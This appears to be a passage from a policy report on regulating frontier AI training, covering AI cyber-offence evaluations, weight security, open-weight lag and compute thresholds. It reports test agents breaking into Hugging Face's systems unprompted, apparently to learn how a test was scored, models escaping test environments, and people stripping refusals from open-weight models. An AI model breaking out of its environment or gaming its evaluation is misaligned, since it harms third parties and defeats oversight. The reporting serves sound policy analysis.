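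Controlled tests give a better idea of how quickly these abilities are growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to capture completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

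The following month, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's improvement from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also finished AISI's second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also measured progress on shorter tasks. For each model, AISI estimated the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the model could complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved them all on every attempt, so the tests had become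 too easy to measure the newest models well.

The ranges are easier than real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

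Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks defenders now have a chance to win "decisively", according to a quote on Anthropic's product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Defenders have several advantages. They can read code that a company keeps secret, search it for flaws before selling the product, and protect millions of people with one patch. They can also reduce the amount of code that strangers can reach, which lowers the risk from flaws that nobody has found yet. After Anthropic reported a flaw to the developers of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, they put about 20% of the relevant code out of reach of users who had not logged in, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*.

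Attackers can skip much of the defenders' work, such as reporting a flaw, repairing it without breaking anything else and persuading customers to install the update. They can also study a new patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack people who have not installed it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in Glasswing, warned in a statement carried by SecurityBrief US that attacks would become faster, more frequent and more sophisticated.

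VulnCheck considers the danger exaggerated. It tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found, and learned of only two that attackers had exploited. This is reassuring only about those vulnerabilities, which defenders knew about and could patch. An attacker with an equally capable model might find different flaws and tell nobody.

Defenders probably gain most where one company controls the code and updates it automatically, as with a browser. Hospitals that take more than a year to patch their systems are likely to be worse off, as are users of open-source programs with overworked maintainers. Nobody seems to have measured whether these models have made successful attacks more or less common overall.

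### Giving defenders access first

Glasswing was meant to give defenders time before similar models became widely available. In June 2026 Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, doubts that the head start was so large. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), he rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, keeping Mythos from the public slowed attackers less than Anthropic hoped.

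OpenAI's April 2026 plan argued for giving advanced models to many vetted defenders instead of a small approved group, according to TechInformed. In October, Anthropic moved in that direction by merging Glasswing with its programme for vetting security professionals, which now has three levels. Defense Access allows work such as studying malicious software and investigating break-ins. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test. Specialized Access covers power grids, flight systems and other targets where a mistake could endanger lives, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

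Anthropic tested how much the first two levels change what Claude Opus 5.5 will do. It gave the model five attempts at each of ten challenges that required planning and carrying out an attack in several stages.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

At the Red Team level, safety depends mostly on vetting customers. Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware, and keeps records to look for misuse. But a dishonest customer who passed the vetting, or someone who stole a customer's account, would face far fewer obstacles than the public does.

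### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI uses to rate biological risks also covers cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model High if it can develop exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

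On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

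These results are serious. OpenAI's explanation of the rating matches the first condition, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but the expert tests it described covered only one browser and one operating system. The company may have more evidence that is unpublished, or it may have chosen to be cautious. It also designed the threshold and judged its own model against it.

OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate monitoring to catch requests that Astra fails to refuse.

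### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit vulnerabilities, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data, though nobody had told them to attack it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it tightened security.

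On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems, according to Anthropic's *Security*, a list of its announcements.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which suggests that the agents were running without them. OpenAI later built a simulation in which models were given very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a marked improvement, but the simulation was based on one known incident, so it cannot rule out other kinds of unauthorised behaviour.

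In all these cases the developers were running the models themselves, so release approval would not have covered the tests.

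## The argument for controlling training rather than use

Because release approval comes too late to prevent harm during testing, some people conclude that governments should step in when a company trains a model. Anderljung and colleagues made an early version of the argument in 2023. They wrote that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent people from misusing a model, and that a model's abilities spread quickly. Updated for 2026, the argument rests on five claims:

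1. The same general training gives a model useful and harmful abilities.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove safeguards that the developer added after training.
3. Thieves can steal weights, insiders can leak them, and developers can publish them.
4. A model can do harm inside the company before its release.
5. Few companies can train frontier models, and a government can find them.

A government that accepted all five would have a reason to attend to training, but it would still have to decide whether to restrict who trains or only require information and security.

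### Whether training can separate useful abilities from harmful ones

Anderljung and colleagues point out that the harm a model does often depends on circumstances that nobody can see during development, so nearly every attempt to block bad uses also hinders good ones. Developers also do not know everything a model can do. For example, users found that models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step.

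Such surprises are a good reason to test models early and often. But they also weaken the case for a licence to train, because an official who has to decide before the run has no model to examine and knows even less about the result than the developer does. The official could still check the company's security and testing plans.

Developers can keep some harmful knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of language models. The models then scored low on tests used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, while their general abilities did not decline. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions another technique that can produce two models, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it.

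A model can have useful abilities without harmful ones, at least when the harmful ones depend on specialised knowledge that few other tasks need. Filtering training data would probably achieve much less in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need the same skills. Users can also give a filtered model the missing documents. Still, developers have to filter data before they train, so a government that wanted filtering would need rules about training. It could apply those rules to every developer without limiting who may train.

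### How long safeguards last once the weights are public

A company can monitor requests, block some of them and ban customers only while it keeps its weights private. Once it publishes them, the main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the testers tried again until it complied.

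Many people publish altered versions of open-weight models. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning changed to stop refusing requests, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Filtering the training data is harder to undo than other safeguards. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text chosen to restore the missing knowledge. The 2026 paper on protein models cites later research in which undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards.

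However, 300 million tokens is not much text. At six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with 10 billion weights on that much text takes 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. One of the chips in the earlier example, running at 30% of its peak, would finish in about 17 hours, at a cost of roughly $50. The filtering therefore withstood a cheap attack, but someone with more money and suitable text might still succeed.

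Less is known about biological models. The developers of Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3-open left data about viruses out of the training sets. Researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing viral genomes. They did not establish how capable Evo 2 would have been without the filtering, so nobody can tell how much of the protection they undid.

### Stolen, leaked and published weights

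In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites.

The largest developers now guard their weights more closely, but perhaps not closely enough. RAND rates security against theft on a five-level scale. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level three or slightly below. At that level a company can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by states with advanced abilities. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* adds that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved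 dozens of employees to security work.

A thief can take weights as soon as they exist, which may be months before release. Release approval comes too late to prevent this, so a government that worries about theft needs security rules that apply during training. Those rules would slow developers down, as Anthropic's delay suggests.

Developers choose whether to publish a model's weights, so a government can forbid publication and still let them train the model and sell access to it. Such a ban would not prevent publication abroad, but neither would a training licence that only domestic companies need.

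### Harm before release

*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the July attack days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. In September, another internal OpenAI model exploited a mistake in a network's settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

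Lawfare argues that rules focused on deployment miss some of the most serious future risks. Even sceptics of regulation accept part of this argument. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) rates the odds of an AI catastrophe as fairly low and is cautious about new rules. But he considers security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals, and he would require companies to report serious incidents with internal models. He also thinks requiring tests before a company uses a model to develop its successor is practical in principle, though he asks who would set the pass mark.

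These incidents are the best evidence for rules that apply before release, but weaker evidence for restricting who trains. OpenAI and Anthropic are experienced and well funded, so any licensing system would probably have approved them both. A licence would have helped only if it had required them to contain their models better, and a security law could require that without a licensing system.

### Few developers at the frontier, more behind it

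The fifth claim is true at the frontier, where few companies can afford a final run. But developers with far less money can reach the same level of ability later. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148, about the same as the 147 of xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took just over 1% of Grok 4's training compute, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative. A government that controlled only the very largest runs would gain months before other developers caught up.

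### How many months a limit buys

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had lagged frontier closed models by an average of four months. The average gap on its index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

On short tasks in AISI's cybersecurity comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like the best models released four months before it. On cyber ranges it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, on an index made only of cybersecurity tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis.

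| What the tests measured | Lag of the best open-weight model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | January–May 2026 |
| General ability (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months | June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and concluded that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. If that applies to Epoch AI's general figure, the lag is closer to eight months. But private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and so exaggerate the gap.

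A more recent test gave similar results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, the simulated company network. That is about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On a separate test of writing exploits, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20.

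Four to seven months is longer than the average patching time outside health care but much shorter than the average within it. It is also shorter than the 11 months between the publication of the US policy on synthetic DNA and the date it takes full effect.

Leading companies already keep their weights private, which gives defenders time before open-weight models catch up. This lag exists without any licence to train. A limit on training would add to it only by delaying the dangerous ability itself. Suppose the United States held up its own developers for six months while foreign open-weight developers, who had been four months behind, kept up their pace. The foreign developers would end up two months ahead. If they depend on copying American models, however, the delay would slow them too, and defenders would gain more time. Nobody seems to have measured how much of their progress comes from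 copying.

### The view that harm depends on the user and the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model's safety depends on how it is used, not on the model alone. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published by AI as Normal Technology, compares making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The same writing ability is useful for a company newsletter and a propaganda campaign, and the model usually has no information about which one its text is for. On this view, governments should regulate what people do with models and protect the systems that people might use them to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor see no meaningful basis for setting a legal threshold on training compute.

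Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to act on the model and sometimes on the system around it or how people use it. *Deep Ignorance* supports that reply, since researchers changed the training data in a way that reduced a specific danger and was hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for everyday skills such as writing and programming than for knowledge that hardly anyone needs for a good purpose.

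The break-in at Hugging Face fits neither view neatly. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the company, so a rule against malicious users would not have prevented the break-in. But the setting mattered a lot, because the agents had a hard test to pass and a way out of the test environment.

### Risk beyond what people can already do

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could do without it. It proposes six steps for assessing that risk. If the worry is that criminals will use an open-weight model to break into hospital computer systems, an analyst would first describe that threat exactly, then find out how often criminals break in without such models and how well hospitals already defend themselves. The analyst would then gather evidence of what the model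 adds, estimate how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They examined earlier research this way and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open-weight models for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse. That remains largely true in biology, where the one large laboratory trial was too small to settle the question. There is more evidence in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click by the victim. An analyst following the six steps would still have to find out what the same work costs a criminal who uses other tools.

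The comparison can mislead when developers apply it one release at a time, because each new model may add little risk beyond the last one that anybody could download, while ten releases together add a lot. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, avoids this problem but may overstate how much risk anyone could still prevent. The method also does not rule out limits on training. A frontier model is by definition ahead of what is available, so its marginal risk is likely to be highest when it is new and to fall as other developers catch up.

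### Using the time to harden defences

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), agrees that advanced AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but argues that governments should not try to keep such models out of reach indefinitely. Although the best model keeps getting more expensive to build, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

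Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, a government trying to keep one dangerous AI ability from spreading would have to monitor more and smaller computers every year, and would succeed less and less.

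Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During that time, governments could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, prepare to produce vaccines quickly, and help power and water companies improve their security. She supports short delays to lengthen the buffer, including the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private. She accepts that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very fast. Her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

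This is a strong objection to a permanent limit aimed at terrorists and criminals, but not to a limit that only tries to slow frontier development. Toner herself says that a government cannot stop someone from running eight GPUs in a basement but has a realistic chance of reducing the number of companies that can build world-class clusters.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can gain a few months at most, and that a single discovery that made training cheaper could erase even that. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Their example is automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made them a routine part of their work.

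Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk and that the US government has been slow to invest in resilience. The many unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing raise the same concern. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous abilities, adds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Months of delay could help a hospital, but only one with money and a plan to use them. This is why Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, propose adaptation as a complement to restrictions, which they expect to become less feasible as more companies learn to build advanced models.

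### Whether limits concentrate power

If only approved companies may train frontier models, those companies and the officials who approve them decide what everyone else can use. Kapoor and colleagues list the spread of decision-making power as a benefit of open-weight models. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that licensing could become a "permanent expansion of government powers" over what people may build, publish and study. They cite the US government, which restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

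Officials may also favour companies they like. Lawfare suggests that passing the US government's informal reviews may depend at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety. Established developers may shape the rules to keep out competitors.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how dependence on a few companies can hurt defenders. When its staff investigated, the safeguards on Anthropic's leading models blocked their work because it looked like an attack, according to CBS News, so they used open-weight models instead. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. Both sides may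 have financial motives, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open-weight model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

Supporters of limits can answer that power over frontier training is already concentrated, because so few companies can pay for it. A rule that covered only the most expensive runs would leave universities and small companies free to train. People can run and alter a model whose weights are published, but its developer still decides what to train next and whether to publish those weights. A limit on the largest runs could even restrain the leading companies, if the government did not exempt them.

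Anthropic's programme for vetted security professionals partly solves Hugging Face's problem, since approved defenders face fewer refusals. But Anthropic decides who counts as a defender, jointly with the US government for the most sensitive work. A disclosure rule carries less of this risk, although officials could still use what they learn to pressure a company.

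## Deciding which training runs are covered

A rule for the largest training runs needs a test that developers can apply before they start. Most laws and bills use a compute threshold. A developer can estimate a run's compute from its own plans, and an official can later compare the estimate with the number of chips the developer used.

### Estimating training compute

For a typical language model, the estimate is:

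training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. They perform about four more to work out how the weight should change.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about:

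6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Austria's regulator, RTR, gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released a year later, is about 13 times as high.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights to process each token, so the formula for training compute (6 × weights × tokens) should count only the weights used per token. If a model has 1 trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each of 15 trillion tokens, its training compute is about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the weights would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model over a threshold of 10^25. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) criticised governments for not specifying how to count such models.

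Developers can also use the earlier formula based on chips, speed and time. The European Commission (2025) describes both approaches in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. The two results should roughly agree, so officials can check a developer's figure by comparing them.

### The thresholds in laws and bills

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP or operations) | What it identifies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
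| EU AI Act (Commission guidelines) | 10^23 | general-purpose models | in force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | general-purpose models presumed to pose "systemic risk" | in force |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | frontier models | enacted |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26, and over $100 million in compute costs | models needing safety plans | vetoed in 2024 |
| US Senate bill S. 5616 | 10^26 | frontier models available in the US | never passed |
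| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | models that developers had to report | revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^23 | models trained mainly on biological sequences | revoked in January 2025 |

According to the European Commission, a general-purpose model must meet the EU's lower figure and be able to generate language, images or video. A model above the higher figure, 10^25, is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

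The American texts count "integer or floating-point" operations or simply "operations", while the EU counts only floating-point ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends the broader wording in case developers change the kind of arithmetic they use.

No experiment shows that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that supporters of SB 1047 chose 10^26 as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 as of July 2024, though a handful of models were probably above 10^25. The American order was therefore aimed at models that did not yet exist, while the EU threshold also covered the best models of the day.

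### A separate threshold for data centres

President Biden's order also required reports about very large computing clusters. The Senate bill in the table, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, defined a covered data centre as a set of machines in one place with a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second. This threshold measures speed, unlike the thresholds for models, which count total operations.

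At full speed, the smallest covered data centre could complete the smallest covered training run, of 10^26 operations, in 11.6 days. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they averaged 40% of their peak speed, the run would take 29 days. The thresholds for data centres and training runs therefore fit together fairly well.

A developer willing to train for longer could still use a smaller site. Marlowe Labs, the invented company that rents 100,000 chips, has a peak capacity of exactly 10^20 operations per second. With half as many chips, running at 30% of peak, it would need 77 days to reach 10^26 operations. It could also split the chips between two sites, since the bill counts only machines in the same place. Marlowe would still have to report the run, but if it kept the run secret, officials could not rely on the data centre's registration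 to learn about it.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose an ability needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, roughly the estimate for Grok 4. If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the ability will come within reach of a run at the threshold after:

years = log(5 × 10^26 ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

The rate of improvement is uncertain, so the table shows the result for three very different rates.

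| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until 10^26 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 times | 11 months | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 5 months | about 1 year |

The earlier comparison of Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 would imply an even faster rate of progress, but that one pair of models is not a reliable guide to the normal rate. Grok 4's training compute is uncertain, and Kimi K2.5's developer may have saved compute by training it on other models' answers.

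A legislator who wants to keep covering the same ability would have to lower the threshold over time. Yet cheaper chips and larger budgets bring more models above any fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Most of them will probably be well behind the frontier by then. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports using compute in regulation but expects progress in hardware and software to weaken many such rules.

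Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. If a government wants to examine only the newest and least understood models, it should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. If it is worried about a particular ability, it should keep lowering the threshold until society has learned to cope with that ability.

In the EU, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's law requires only an annual reassessment.

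Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July left developers' existing duties for general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

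Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year. Officials would then not have to argue repeatedly over the number. But a developer planning a run would have to guess what its competitors were about to release. The threshold would also cover some models every year, even if all of them were harmless.

### What training compute misses

When governments first proposed compute thresholds, pre-training accounted for roughly 99% of a typical model's training compute. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share used for later training, including reinforcement learning, at 10% to 20%. If a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and later training makes up 20% of the total, the whole run comes to about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. That run exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts the later training.

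Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used for pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, that many companies may fine-tune the same model, and that measuring the compute for each version would be burdensome. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must instead count the compute used for everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler wrote before OpenAI released o1, the model that made reinforcement learning a major part of frontier training. The EU's approach now seems better, because excluding reinforcement learning would leave out some of the training that makes models more capable.

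The rule still has to settle many details. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count work twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier copy, and whether it should count work on an experimental technique that failed to improve the model. If a model kept learning while customers used it, its training might never end. States could answer these questions differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's did not. A developer close to the threshold would also have a good reason to choose the most favourable way of counting.

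Even a perfect count of training computation would not include computation after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons before it answers and generally does better with more time. A user can also ask a model for many answers and pick the best. Both techniques use inference-time compute, the computation a model performs when it answers a request.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could become as powerful as one above it by using more compute at inference time. This has limits, since a model like GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more inference compute. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would put the same model over it for one customer and under it for another, and the developer could not know the total before training.

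*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how, when progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, regulators could see which companies were gathering chips and roughly predict how capable the next model would be. That prediction has become less reliable now that a newer model, such as GPT-5, may take less training compute than the one before it.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from a law firm, explains that the student could nearly match the teacher's abilities with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still classify the student as a systemic risk based on tests, but it would first have to notice it. Developers have released small models with strong abilities. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics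 and coding within months, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the company's mini models probably didn't exceed 10^26 FLOP.

President Biden's order set the compute threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data at one thousandth of the general threshold. Evo 2's training compute was about 20 times the lower threshold but only 2% of the general one. Hooker points out that a developer could keep biological sequences below half of the training data and so face only the general threshold.

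A lower compute threshold does not clearly identify dangerous biological models either. Hooker notes that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold sixfold without seeming riskier than earlier models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, where data quality matters more and many laboratories can afford the computation. A rule based on the type of data or on tests of particular abilities would probably work better for these models.

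### When a modified model counts as a new one

If every fine-tuned copy of a model counted as a new frontier model, thousands of small companies would have to comply. If none did, a company could make major changes to an open-weight model without taking on any duties.

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model over a weekend on 36 chips running at 30% of their peak would use about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a six-thousandth of the threshold.

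A company may not know how much compute the original developer used. If it cannot estimate the figure, it must use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields, another law firm.

The rule spares most businesses from paperwork, but it measures the compute used to modify a model, and a small amount can be enough to remove a safeguard. The limit is a third of the compute used to train the original model, so it rises with the size of the original. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 405B and stay below the limit, although a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

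### Triggers based on spending or revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large companies instead of individual models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper.

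Marlowe will pay $720 million for its final run, so it would be covered if its experiments, staff and other research cost more than $280 million in the same year. This test counts the many small runs that a threshold for individual runs would miss. The government could then regulate things that have little to do with any one model, such as whether the company vets its staff or protects valuable discoveries about algorithms.

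Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies' spending to change more slowly than the technology and to be easier for legislators to follow. They estimate that only five to ten American companies develop frontier systems. A high spending threshold would not cover start-ups.

A threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending would miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply. An American company might be able to build a model like Kimi K2.5 for much less than that. Large companies might also stay below the threshold by moving research to affiliates or arguing that some of it serves another purpose. A law could require officials to add up the spending of related companies, but they would have to examine the companies' accounts.

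California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but a revenue test would miss a start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains a frontier model before it sells anything, while a spending test would cover it.

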